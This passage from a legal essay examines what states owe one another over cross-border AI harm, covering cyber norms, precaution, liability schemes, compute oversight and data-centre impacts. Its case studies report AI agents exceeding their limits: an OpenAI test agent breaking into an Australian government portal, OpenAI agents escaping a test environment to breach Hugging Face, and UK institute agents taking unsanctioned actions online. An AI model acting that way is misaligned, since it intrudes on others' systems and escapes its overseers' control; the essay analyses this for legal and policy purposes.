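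Besson also describes how states and courts have tried to make due diligence more precise, by relying on scientific and professional standards and by replacing the question of what was reasonable with a checklist of procedures. Both make compliance easier to judge, but a state can complete an impact assessment and then take no sensible precaution. If states and courts come to rely on technical standards for AI too, the people who write those standards will in effect decide how much care states owe one another.

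### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have argued for over a decade about whether they must stop harmful computer operations that start on their territory. Because AI agents do most of their damage through networks, this dispute is probably more relevant to AI than the disputes over cross-border smoke.

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that no state should knowingly let anyone use its territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" using information and communications technologies. The experts called this norm, 13(c), voluntary and non-binding, and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus. Legal scholars took a different view in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under its Rule 6, states already have a binding duty of due diligence over operations from their territory that affect other states'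 rights and have serious consequences for them.

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) reports that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in this field as an obligation. Costa Rica went further in a 2023 statement that extended the no-harm rule to significant non-physical harm. Coco and de Souza Dias list Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as sceptical by 2021, though New Zealand less clearly than the rest. One reason for caution is the burden of policing networks. The UN working group that finished in July 2025 did not settle the question, and its final report still treats the UN norms as voluntary.

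A handful of named governments on each side, out of more than 190, is too small a sample to show what states in general accept. Coco and de Souza Dias think it is a mistake to look for a special "cyber" rule, because general international law applies to new technology by default. They conclude that states already have a "patchwork" of duties, including the Corfu Channel principle and the no-harm rule, whether or not they agree on a rule called due diligence.

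This is a good argument for starting from the existing duties. Nobody thinks Albania would have escaped responsibility if the mines had been of a new kind, so a sceptic needs to explain why computers are different. The argument is weaker on what those duties contain. Custom covers a particular kind of digital harm only if states accept that it does, and the sceptical governments' statements are evidence that some do not.

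Norm 13(c) may not require states to stop a private company's AI agent from breaking into a foreign website on its own initiative. The norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which are breaches of international law by a state or an international organization, and such an intrusion may not be one. The Corfu Channel principle covers acts "contrary to the rights of other States", which Coco and de Souza Dias argue private persons can also commit. That makes it more useful for AI, although states disagree about whether an intrusion that damages nothing violates another state's rights.

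### Do the existing rules already cover AI?

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias apply both rules to AI. They argue that states must exercise due diligence in the design, development and use of the technology, which may require impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. In their view, a state is responsible for its own failure to take care, whether or not any individual can be held responsible for an AI system's error.

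The Corfu Channel principle applies only if the state knew, or should have known, about an act contrary to another state's rights. The no-harm rule requires significant harm but also covers lawful activities. Because this rule depends on risk, Coco and Dias consider it especially suitable for systems that behave unpredictably.

One of their examples is a state that lets companies on its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another country, although the software was never trained to recognize them. AI systems are well known to fail on people missing from their training data, so the state should have known that harm could follow. The cancer-detection software mentioned earlier failed in this way when it misdiagnosed patients whose skin tones were missing from its data. General knowledge about AI can be enough in a case like this, because the weakness is specific and easy to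 check. But a state should not be expected to foresee every failure merely because all machine learning sometimes fails. Almost any activity would then count as risky, which the commission's threshold is meant to prevent.

Their case for including non-physical harm is less persuasive. They point out that the commission's first rapporteur on the subject never meant to confine it to ecology, and that past practice recognizes revenue lost when boundaries were drawn, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. But the anxiety and relocation stem from physical dangers, and the example of lost revenue comes from a separate opinion by one judge. They also cite treaties on telecommunications and broadcasting, including a 1936 convention against broadcasts that incite war. These treaties show that states can agree to prevent non-physical harm, but they bind only their parties,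 and states may have written them because custom did not cover the matter. Costa Rica's statement is better evidence because it directly expresses a state's view of the law, but many more states would have to make similar statements to establish a customary rule.

Coco and Dias also hold that a state breaches the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. The rule would then be of little use against a danger that might kill millions, because nobody could invoke a breach in time. Besson reports that the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée takes a different view, that states can breach duties of prevention under environmental law before any harm occurs. Pulp Mills gives her view some support, since Uruguay broke its duty to inform even though Argentina did not prove pollution, but that duty came from a treaty. Brunnée's view better fits a rule meant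 to prevent harm. A state that lets a company run an untested AI controller at a reactor near its border has failed to take care from the first day, even if the reactor never leaks.

### Precaution and the risk of extinction

The most ambitious legal argument about AI concerns human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that states already have a duty to reduce this risk by regulating AI. Their argument runs as follows:

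1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally agree that the chance is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures when the harm could be grave and irreversible.
3. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it now reaches beyond the environment to existential threats.
4. Human rights law obliges states to protect life actively as well as to refrain from killing.
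5. Read together with precaution, the right to life obliges states to regulate AI even though nobody can establish how probable extinction is.

For the first step, they cite a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, over a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many specialists take the danger seriously. It does not measure the danger itself, but the argument requires only a credible risk.

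The third step is the weakest. General principles of law are a source of international law alongside treaties and custom, so precaution would bind states without their specific consent if it were such a principle. The evidence that it is one is mixed. Many environmental treaties include precaution, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law. But the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide its status in a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, and the International Court of Justice said in Pulp Mills only that precaution may be relevant to interpreting the river treaty in that case. The court went further in its 2025 climate opinion, using precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and as part of due diligence, but this is still not a free-standing duty to regulate any grave risk.

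The standard text of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, is also narrower than the argument needs. It covers "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation", and states apply it according to their capabilities. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact scope. Extending it to threats to human survival may be sensible, since people deserve at least as much protection as the environment, but that doesn't show that the law already extends that far.

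A more modest argument reaches much of the same result. The 2001 articles already cover a low probability of disastrous harm, and the commission accepts that prevention may call for caution without full scientific certainty. Precaution then affects how much diligence a state owes under an established rule and does not have to create the duty by itself. The requirement of physical consequences remains an obstacle, particularly if the disaster would result from people misusing a model. But if an AI system itself caused mass death, it would be difficult to deny that the consequences were physical.

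Governments often dispute whether they owe human rights duties to people abroad, but that dispute matters less for extinction risks, because extinction would also kill their own populations, whose lives they undoubtedly have to protect. However, the European Court of Human Rights generally requires a "real and immediate" risk before it finds that a state should have acted to protect someone's life. A danger of unknown probability and date seems unlikely to meet this usual test, although Besson notes that the court has sometimes relaxed the immediacy requirement for vulnerable victims.

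Governments that accept the duty could still disagree about what it requires. One might think a reporting law is enough, while another might think the most capable systems should not be built. Precaution alone does not settle the disagreement, because slowing AI down could also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines. A state that had examined the danger and adopted a weak but plausible law would have a fair defence, at least until other states agreed on more specific requirements.

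## What would these duties have required in the AI incidents of 2026?

The Australian breach of June 2026 did far less damage than the dangers just discussed could do, but it is a good test of the six candidate duties. Official documents establish most of the dates, and the two governments are close allies with no obvious wish to hurt each other.

### Ninety-two days

In an internal test, OpenAI had an agent look up public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age, which drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It got in before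 dawn on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States.

The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

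OpenAI discovered the breach in August while searching billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Canberra time) | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
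| Nobody notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| OpenAI knows, Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| The warning is somewhere inside the Australian government | 10 to 19 September | 9 | Australia |

(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the discovery on 11 August, a day earlier.) OpenAI told ITPro that it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts". A rule that gave companies three days to report would have cut 26 of the 92 days. Better monitoring could have cut up to 54, so a duty to notify removes only part of the delay, even when everyone obeys it.

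The delay mattered because another intruder could have used the weakness in the portal while it stayed open. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Those figures are for flaws in general, not this portal. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said in September that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network.

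At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. They conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, though it has not published the full review. It plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027.

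Nobody has settled whether the breach was a crime. ITPro points out that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the incident raised the question. Head Topics later reported that the agent had broken no current law, but Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, says it is unclear whether the agent broke the law. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

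### Did the United States meet the six duties?

The United States, as the home state, probably did not break the no-harm rule, because Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor". It could still have failed to meet some of the six candidate duties, which go further than that rule.

**Whether the June breach was foreseeable is impossible to judge, but any later case clearly would be.** On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The warning came four days after the breach. Governments seldom agree a joint text that quickly, so American officials probably knew of the general danger beforehand. But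 the warning was about attackers using AI, so it doesn't show that officials knew a company's own agent might break into a foreign website during a test.

That excuse no longer holds. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By late September it had disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic and Google have also disclosed that organizations were breached. The US government should now at least be asking the companies which systems their test agents can reach.

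**It is impossible to judge whether the United States met its duty to prevent harm, though some evidence counts against it.** OpenAI probably would have stopped the breach or cut it short if it had kept an agent without normal safeguards off the live internet and monitored its runs as they happened. It did neither, or did so ineffectively. If no American rule required such precautions for internal tests, that gap counts against the United States, much as Britain's outdated laws counted against it in the *Alabama* arbitration. If a rule did require them, OpenAI broke it, and the United States is at fault only if officials had neglected to enforce it.

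This agent did its damage during an internal test, without ever being on sale. Legislators can easily overlook such tests because it is natural to regulate AI when a company offers it to the public.

**The duty to notify was not met.** Albanese said that there was no notification "at all" until 10 September, when OpenAI sent one. This is the only duty of the six that an outsider can judge from the dates alone. It is harder to say whether the US government was at fault, because it may not have known about the breach. It does not appear in Information Age's timeline between the breach and 15 September, when Australian staff confirmed the flaw. If it didn't know because it had never required companies to report, its ignorance was avoidable.

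Pemmaraju recounts that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states concluded one treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. The 1992 Rio Declaration then called for "prior and timely notification" of activities that may seriously harm the environment across borders. A nuclear regulator usually knows where every reactor is and hears quickly when one fails. When an AI system fails, the company knows first, so a treaty that bound only governments would achieve little unless each government also required its companies to report.

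Sending every report through the home state would add a stage to the three in the table. It would probably be better for the company to tell the affected organization directly, within days, and copy in both governments, with the home state punishing late reports. Each country would also need a contact point staffed at all hours. The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September, but Australia learned of this incident through a mailbox for the public. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived.

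**The duty to consult hardly fits this incident, so it is impossible to judge whether the US government met it.** Nobody at OpenAI planned to enter an Australian system, so the US government had no particular government to consult about the test. It could have asked other governments what rules they wanted for tests on the live internet, and it is reasonable to expect that from now on.

**The United States met the duty to cooperate in general, but it is impossible to judge whether it did so in this incident.** American agencies are part of the Five Eyes group that issued the June warning, and sharing such assessments is cooperation. OpenAI gave the affected organizations technical information, but a company's action doesn't show whether the government cooperated. A better test will be how Washington responds to Australian regulation of AI. According to Cyprus Mail, it has already criticized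 Australia for banning social media for children under 16. A home state is free to criticize, but if it left its AI companies unregulated and also pressed Australia not to regulate them, that would be hard to call cooperation.

**It is impossible to judge whether the United States owes repair, and the sum would be small.** OpenAI apologized, according to Arab48. Australia had to investigate, patch its systems and run a review, and Head Topics expects no consequences for the company. The United States would owe repair only if it had breached another duty. The one clear failure, over notification, caused no measured loss.

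### When a government runs the agent

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The behaviour resembles that of OpenAI's agent, but the legal question is different because a state body ran the tests.

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. A private company's conduct normally isn't attributable, but there are exceptions, for example when the state directs or controls the conduct or later adopts it as its own. Neither seems to apply here, because OpenAI described its test as an internal evaluation. The United States can therefore be responsible only for its own failure to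 take care.

Different rules apply to public bodies. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, cites the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on prevention of the same year. They make a state responsible for the actions of its organs even when those organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Britain could not avoid responsibility for the 19 actions merely because nobody had approved them.

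Britain seems responsible for what the agents did even if an AI agent is a tool and not a disobedient official. If it is a tool, the only conduct attributable to Britain may be the institute's decision to run the tests with a live connection, with what followed being an accident. But Marques argues that a state that chooses to deploy an AI system is responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen. He is writing about states' cyber operations, especially military ones, so applying his argument to a safety test stretches it a little. It still seems right here, because the institute exists to find out how models misbehave and could reasonably have foreseen that these ones might.

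Suppose an agent had entered the Medicare portal during one of the British tests, even though the staff had taken every reasonable precaution. If states have a duty not to break into each other's government systems, Britain would have breached it, and the precautions would probably not excuse the breach. In OpenAI's case, where the duty is one of due diligence, reasonable precautions by the US government would be a complete defence.

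Attributing an action to a state doesn't make it unlawful, however. An agent that opens a public web page against instructions breaches no international obligation, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage breaches one.

Under these rules, a government that tests models itself takes on more legal risk than one that leaves testing to the companies, even though it is probably behaving more responsibly. Australia will soon face this problem because its AI Safety Institute is to carry out independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Governments should keep testing, but isolate the tests and disclose any escapes quickly, because a government that stopped testing would know less about the dangers it is supposed to prevent.

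### Who pays?

The International Law Commission argued for decades about who should pay for cross-border harm. Pemmaraju recounts that its first rapporteur on the subject, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that a state's failure to take a preventive step, such as informing another state, should not by itself give the other state the right to bring a claim. Under that rule, Australia could not have claimed anything for late notice alone. Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barbosa, at first wanted the state to be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had done nothing wrong. Others objected that the activities in question were lawful. In the 1990s Barbosa proposed instead that the state would be liable if it had failed in due diligence, and the operator would be liable for the harm whether or not it was at fault.

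The commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss recommend that each state ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims abroad. The state should hold operators liable first, without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if this runs out. Foreign victims should have remedies in its courts as good as those of its own people. These are only recommendations, and the General Assembly merely took note of them.

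Under the principles, OpenAI would be the operator in the Medicare breach because it controlled the agent at the time. Australia would not need to prove carelessness. But the claim would probably still fail, because the principles cover the same hazardous activities as the 2001 articles and require significant damage. The principles would also work less well if a customer had been running the agent, because the customer might then count as the operator even though only the developer could have changed the model.

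AI governance might borrow from working schemes in other fields. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares arrangements for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran follows the political scientist Louis Pauly in sorting risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes.

Private insurance works best for simple harms with a known victim and a measurable loss. Insurers are already piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. The Medicare breach was this kind of harm, and an insurer could have paid for the clean-up without anyone deciding who was to blame.

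Nuclear accidents are also fairly simple in this sense, but their effects last for years and the losses can exceed what any insurer will cover. Private insurance pays up to a limit, and the state often provides further cover. Such schemes commonly channel liability to the operator alone, so victims need not sue each supplier. Suppose an AI agent disabled another country's payment system and caused losses of $900 million. The developer's insurance might pay the first $300 million, a fund financed by all large developers the next $400 million, and the home state the last $200 million. If the losses were $250 million, the home state would pay nothing. It would pay only for the worst accidents, which would give it a financial reason to supervise the companies that could cause them.

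Vaccine schemes pay injured people from a public or semi-public fund. Tran doubts that they justify using public money to compensate people harmed by AI, because vaccination protects everyone, while much AI is a private product without that benefit. A levy on developers would answer that objection and still spare victims a long lawsuit.

The financial model applies to crises that spread quickly across borders, as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure might. The main task is to contain the damage, and Tran cites the International Monetary Fund's interventions after financial crises as a precedent. Governments tend to act alone in such emergencies, but the disadvantages of doing so quickly become obvious. Environmental damage is the least encouraging comparison. The harm is slow and spread over many people, like the long-term effects of AI on culture or public information, and no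 government feels much urgency about it.

Any of these schemes would be difficult to apply across borders. Courts must first decide which country's law applies, and countries differ in what they compensate and in how well their courts work. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but it would have raised these questions even with only one victim. In another of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on a model published by the US company Meta, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is not.

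Tran does not propose a specific scheme and thinks rivalry over AI makes a binding one unlikely. The nuclear model is probably the best starting point for serious accidents, because few companies build the most capable agents and their home states are rich enough to guarantee their liabilities. It would do little about harm from published model weights, because anyone can run them and nobody insures them.

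### Why did Australia complain to a company?

When Albanese learned of the breach, he complained to Altman. Press accounts report no legal claim by Australia against the United States. Australia may have made a private diplomatic protest, but its public response has mostly consisted of new rules for companies.

Arab48 lists six planned obligations for developers of advanced models: protecting the models, managing serious risks, allowing independent assessments, reporting incidents quickly, publishing safety frameworks and keeping up with revised standards. Officials also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This closely resembles due diligence, except that the company owes the duty of care, and a court that can impose a penalty decides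 whether the company has met it.

None of this is law yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and Arab48 notes that accepting the recommendations creates no new crimes. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible because OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and a company that feared prosecution might search less carefully.

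Rules like these can work without help from Washington as long as the company wants to do business in Australia. They are much weaker against a developer with no customers or staff there. Australia would then need help from the developer's home state, so it would matter whether that state accepted that it owed Australia anything.

Australia's silence does not mean it thinks the United States owed it nothing. Silence counts as acceptance of a legal position only when the circumstances call for a protest, and a minor breach by a company that apologized hardly calls for one. Australia also had practical reasons not to protest to its ally. It could not have taken the United States to court without US consent, and relations over technology were already tense. A government about to test AI agents itself may also hesitate to argue for strict duties that other states could invoke against it.

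Silence of this kind was common long before AI. Quentin-Baxter observed in 1983 that states in such disputes usually set aside the question of their rights under customary law and look for a deal. He still concluded from their practice as a whole that a state where a danger arises has a duty to contain it. The Medicare affair is consistent with his conclusion but adds almost no evidence for it, because Australia dealt with a company, not another state. If Australia had asked the US government what it requires of companies that test agents on the live internet, the answer would have put on record what the leading home state thinks it owes other states.

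## What does a state that hosts AI data centres owe other states?

OpenAI ran its own agent in the Medicare breach, so there was no doubt which company was responsible. Responsibility is harder to trace when a company rents out its computers. Suppose a US cloud company (the compute provider) owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents part of it to a Brazilian firm, whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's network in Portugal. Brazil is the home state, Malaysia is the host state, Portugal is the affected state, and the United States is the compute provider's state.

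### Who can see what

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Brazilian customer | Its own code and data, and what the agent does | Change or stop the agent |
| The US provider | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but normally not their code or data | Cut off the account |
| Malaysia (host state) | The building, its power and water use, and whatever Malaysian law makes the provider disclose | Inspect the site, set licence conditions, order a shutdown |
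| Brazil (home state) | Whatever it makes the customer report | Regulate or prosecute the customer |
| The United States (provider's state) | Whatever it makes the provider report, including about sites abroad | Regulate the provider |
| Portugal (affected state) | The damage, and perhaps an internet address in Malaysia | Ask the others for help |

Portugal will probably contact Malaysia first, because the internet address leads there. Malaysia knows almost nothing about the agent, but it has authority over a provider that knows more.

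*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn without reading its customers' code or data. Billing records show who rented which chips and for how long. Chip activity, power use and network traffic probably reveal whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. They don't reveal what data went into the model or whether the customer tested it for safety. A provider can easily cut off a whole account, but it can't yet pick out one misbehaving model without looking at the customer's code or data. In the example, stopping the agent might therefore mean shutting down everything else the Brazilian firm runs there.

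The United States may be able to learn more about the Malaysian site than Malaysia can. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data that US providers store abroad.

Malaysia probably had no reason to suspect the agent until Portugal called. If the break-in violated Portugal's rights, the Corfu Channel principle requires Malaysia to act now that it knows, and it can do so quickly only if someone recorded which customer was using the machines.

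### Identifying customers and reporting large training runs

Rules against money laundering already require banks to check who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Providers would verify each customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the compute was for. They would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose source of money could not be identified. Egan and Heim suggested applying the scheme above a threshold set at the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4.

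A provider can use a customer's bills to estimate how many operations the customer has run, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of the time they are busy, and the length of the rental. For example, 40,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and are busy a third of the time perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

A customer can evade the 10²⁶-operation threshold by splitting the work among providers. If it buys 4 × 10²⁵ operations from each of three providers, its total exceeds the threshold, but no single provider sees this. Bank customers did much the same by splitting transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting limit. Providers could compare records, though Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this. Heim and colleagues also suggest measuring how fast a customer uses compute, since a high rate can reveal a large project before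 the total does.

The bigger weakness is that a training threshold misses most of the spillovers seen so far. The agent in the Portuguese hospital might need only a few chips, and its operator might not have trained the model. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would not catch every dangerous model. To help an affected state, a host would have to require identity checks on many more customers, and training reports from only the very largest.

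In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could lead to a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule would harm users' privacy and even US national security.

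The Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule rested partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so the repeal left part of its legal basis in place. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department appears never to have finalized it.

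The United States has since used chip export licences to regulate some foreign data centres. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before using chips already on site to serve such a customer. To comply, operators have to find out where their large customers are headquartered. But because the rule aims to keep compute from Chinese companies, it gives operators no reason to look closely at, for example, a Brazilian customer.

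In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed, by 369 votes to 22, a bill that would go further and let the department regulate remote access. The department does not currently treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

International law does not require the host state to take any of these measures. *From Compute to Coercion* (Luo, 2026) argues that providers have no general duty of due diligence under international law, but that a state with such a duty can carry it out by regulating them. The state would require more of a provider as the danger, the provider's knowledge and its control over the customer increased. Luo's measures include checking identities, preserving records, reporting certain high-risk activities and suspending access in defined cases.

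A host state could reasonably require a provider to identify anyone who rents more than a trivial number of AI chips, keep the records for a fixed period, and answer an urgent request from an affected state within hours. This seems the most practical of the duties a host might owe, and even a poor host could take it on, because the provider would do most of the work. The host would need one official reachable by phone and the power to order a suspension.

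A host state that acts alone may drive customers to a country that does no checks. Heim and colleagues propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. They admit that governments agree much more about organized crime than about AI, and that some may advertise lax rules as Ireland advertised low taxes.

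Governments could also use the records to spy. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to hand over data from more than 42,000 accounts. The provider should therefore keep the records itself and release them only in response to a specific complaint.

### Guarding model files and chips

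Thieves might target a data centre for its chips or for the files that hold a model's weights. Stolen weights are the greater danger to other countries, because nobody can recall the copies. Heim and colleagues think the locks, guards and firewalls of many providers, together with sensible precautions by the customer, will probably stop opportunistic thieves but not well-funded experts. Other states can't reasonably expect a small host to keep out a major power's intelligence service, but they can expect it to set minimum security requirements and make the provider report a theft at once, so that other governments have time to prepare for whatever the model can do.

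This duty rests mainly on responsible sovereignty. The no-harm rule is a doubtful basis for it, just as it is when criminals use model weights that someone else has published.

A host doesn't generally owe every state a duty to stop diversion, which means shipping chips on to a buyer who isn't supposed to have them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the shipments broke US export rules, but they did not by themselves harm anyone in Portugal or Brazil. A host that stops diversion is helping the United States to enforce its own policy. It may have promised to do so, and it may have good reasons of its own. The case is different if the host knows that the buyer plans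 to use the chips to hurt people.

Congress may soon require better tracking. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, wants every exported chip tagged so the US government can tell which country it is in. A tag could show that a chip was still in Malaysia, but not that a company in Brazil was using it remotely.

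### Assessing environmental effects across a border

For the environmental burdens of data centres, the best model is probably the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty named after the Finnish city where states adopted it. Most of its parties are in Europe and Central Asia, though Canada is one too. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The convention makes duties similar to those in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles binding on its parties:

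1. A state that is considering a project on the treaty's list works out whether it is likely to cause significant harm across a border.
2. If so, the state notifies the countries that the project may affect, no later than it informs its own public.
3. An affected country that wants to take part receives the environmental assessment, and its residents can comment on the same terms as the host's.
4. The governments consult about alternatives and ways to reduce the damage.
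5. The host decides, but it must take account of the comments and explain its reasons.

A government that thinks its neighbour should have notified it can ask an inquiry commission whether significant harm is likely.

Data centres are not on the list, but power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more are. A gas plant turns perhaps half its heat into electricity, so a data centre with its own 200-megawatt gas plant would probably fall under the treaty. An identical data centre that bought its power from the grid would not, unless the governments agreed to treat it as if it were listed. The list also covers projects that pump at least 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year, but hardly any data centre would reach that threshold, which is nearly 2% of the water the International Energy Agency estimates all the world's data centres consume. It would make more sense to list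 all data centres above a certain electrical capacity, wherever their power comes from.

Listing data centres would not solve the problem of cumulative effects. Ten data centres that each took 1% of a shared river might all look harmless, but the country downstream would lose 10% of the river's water. According to *Data Center Resource Consumption* (2026), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, even where the law requires an environmental assessment, the assessment rarely accounts for the combined effect of several developments.

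Domestic law can work well when the people affected live in the host state. NatureFinance (2025) reports that a court in Santiago, Chile, made Google revise its application to build a data centre, particularly the water-intensive cooling system, because of a long drought. People across the border may have no court to go to, but the Espoo procedure at least gives them a hearing. The procedure is much less useful for greenhouse gases, because they affect every country and the host would have to notify all of them about each project.

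#### Do companies seek out dirtier grids?

*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, a preprint released before journal review, tries to measure how much environmental harm companies move abroad, using 247 AI data-centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It combines an event study, which looks for changes around a given date, with a model of the sites' carbon emissions and water use. Its main finding is that each extra 100 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour on the local grid raises a place's probability of attracting new data-centre capacity by 8.1 percentage points.

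If that is right, companies are building where electricity is dirtier, but lax rules may not be the reason. Grids with a lot of coal or gas may also have cheap or spare power. Built In's *Are We Building AI Data Centers in the Wrong Places?* reports that data centres in the United States cluster in states with tax incentives, dense fibre networks and established cloud hubs. If those states also tend to have dirtier grids, the preprint's correlation could appear without any company having considered emissions.

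The preprint's figures also have problems. It gives the median difference between offshore sites and the alternative as 348 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. Even coal power emits only about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour, so the unit is presumably grams. With that correction, the first-year total of 21.4 million tonnes of CO₂ implies about 61 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The water figures, 0.49 litres per kilowatt-hour and 1.78 billion litres in total, imply less than 4 billion. Calculations from medians need not match the totals exactly, but a seventeenfold gap needs an explanation.

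The preprint concludes that these volumes, about 7 million litres or three Olympic swimming pools per project, are large enough to count as "appreciable harm" under the customary duty of prevention. This doesn't follow either, because taking water harms another state only if the two states share the source. The finding that only 7% of the companies report their water use is more useful. It suggests that most of the water estimates come from a model, and that a host could do some good by requiring operators to publish how much they use.

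### What hosts have agreed to so far

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern certain data centres in the kingdom, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Such data centres are often called data embassies. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement under which Luxembourg hosts Estonian data.

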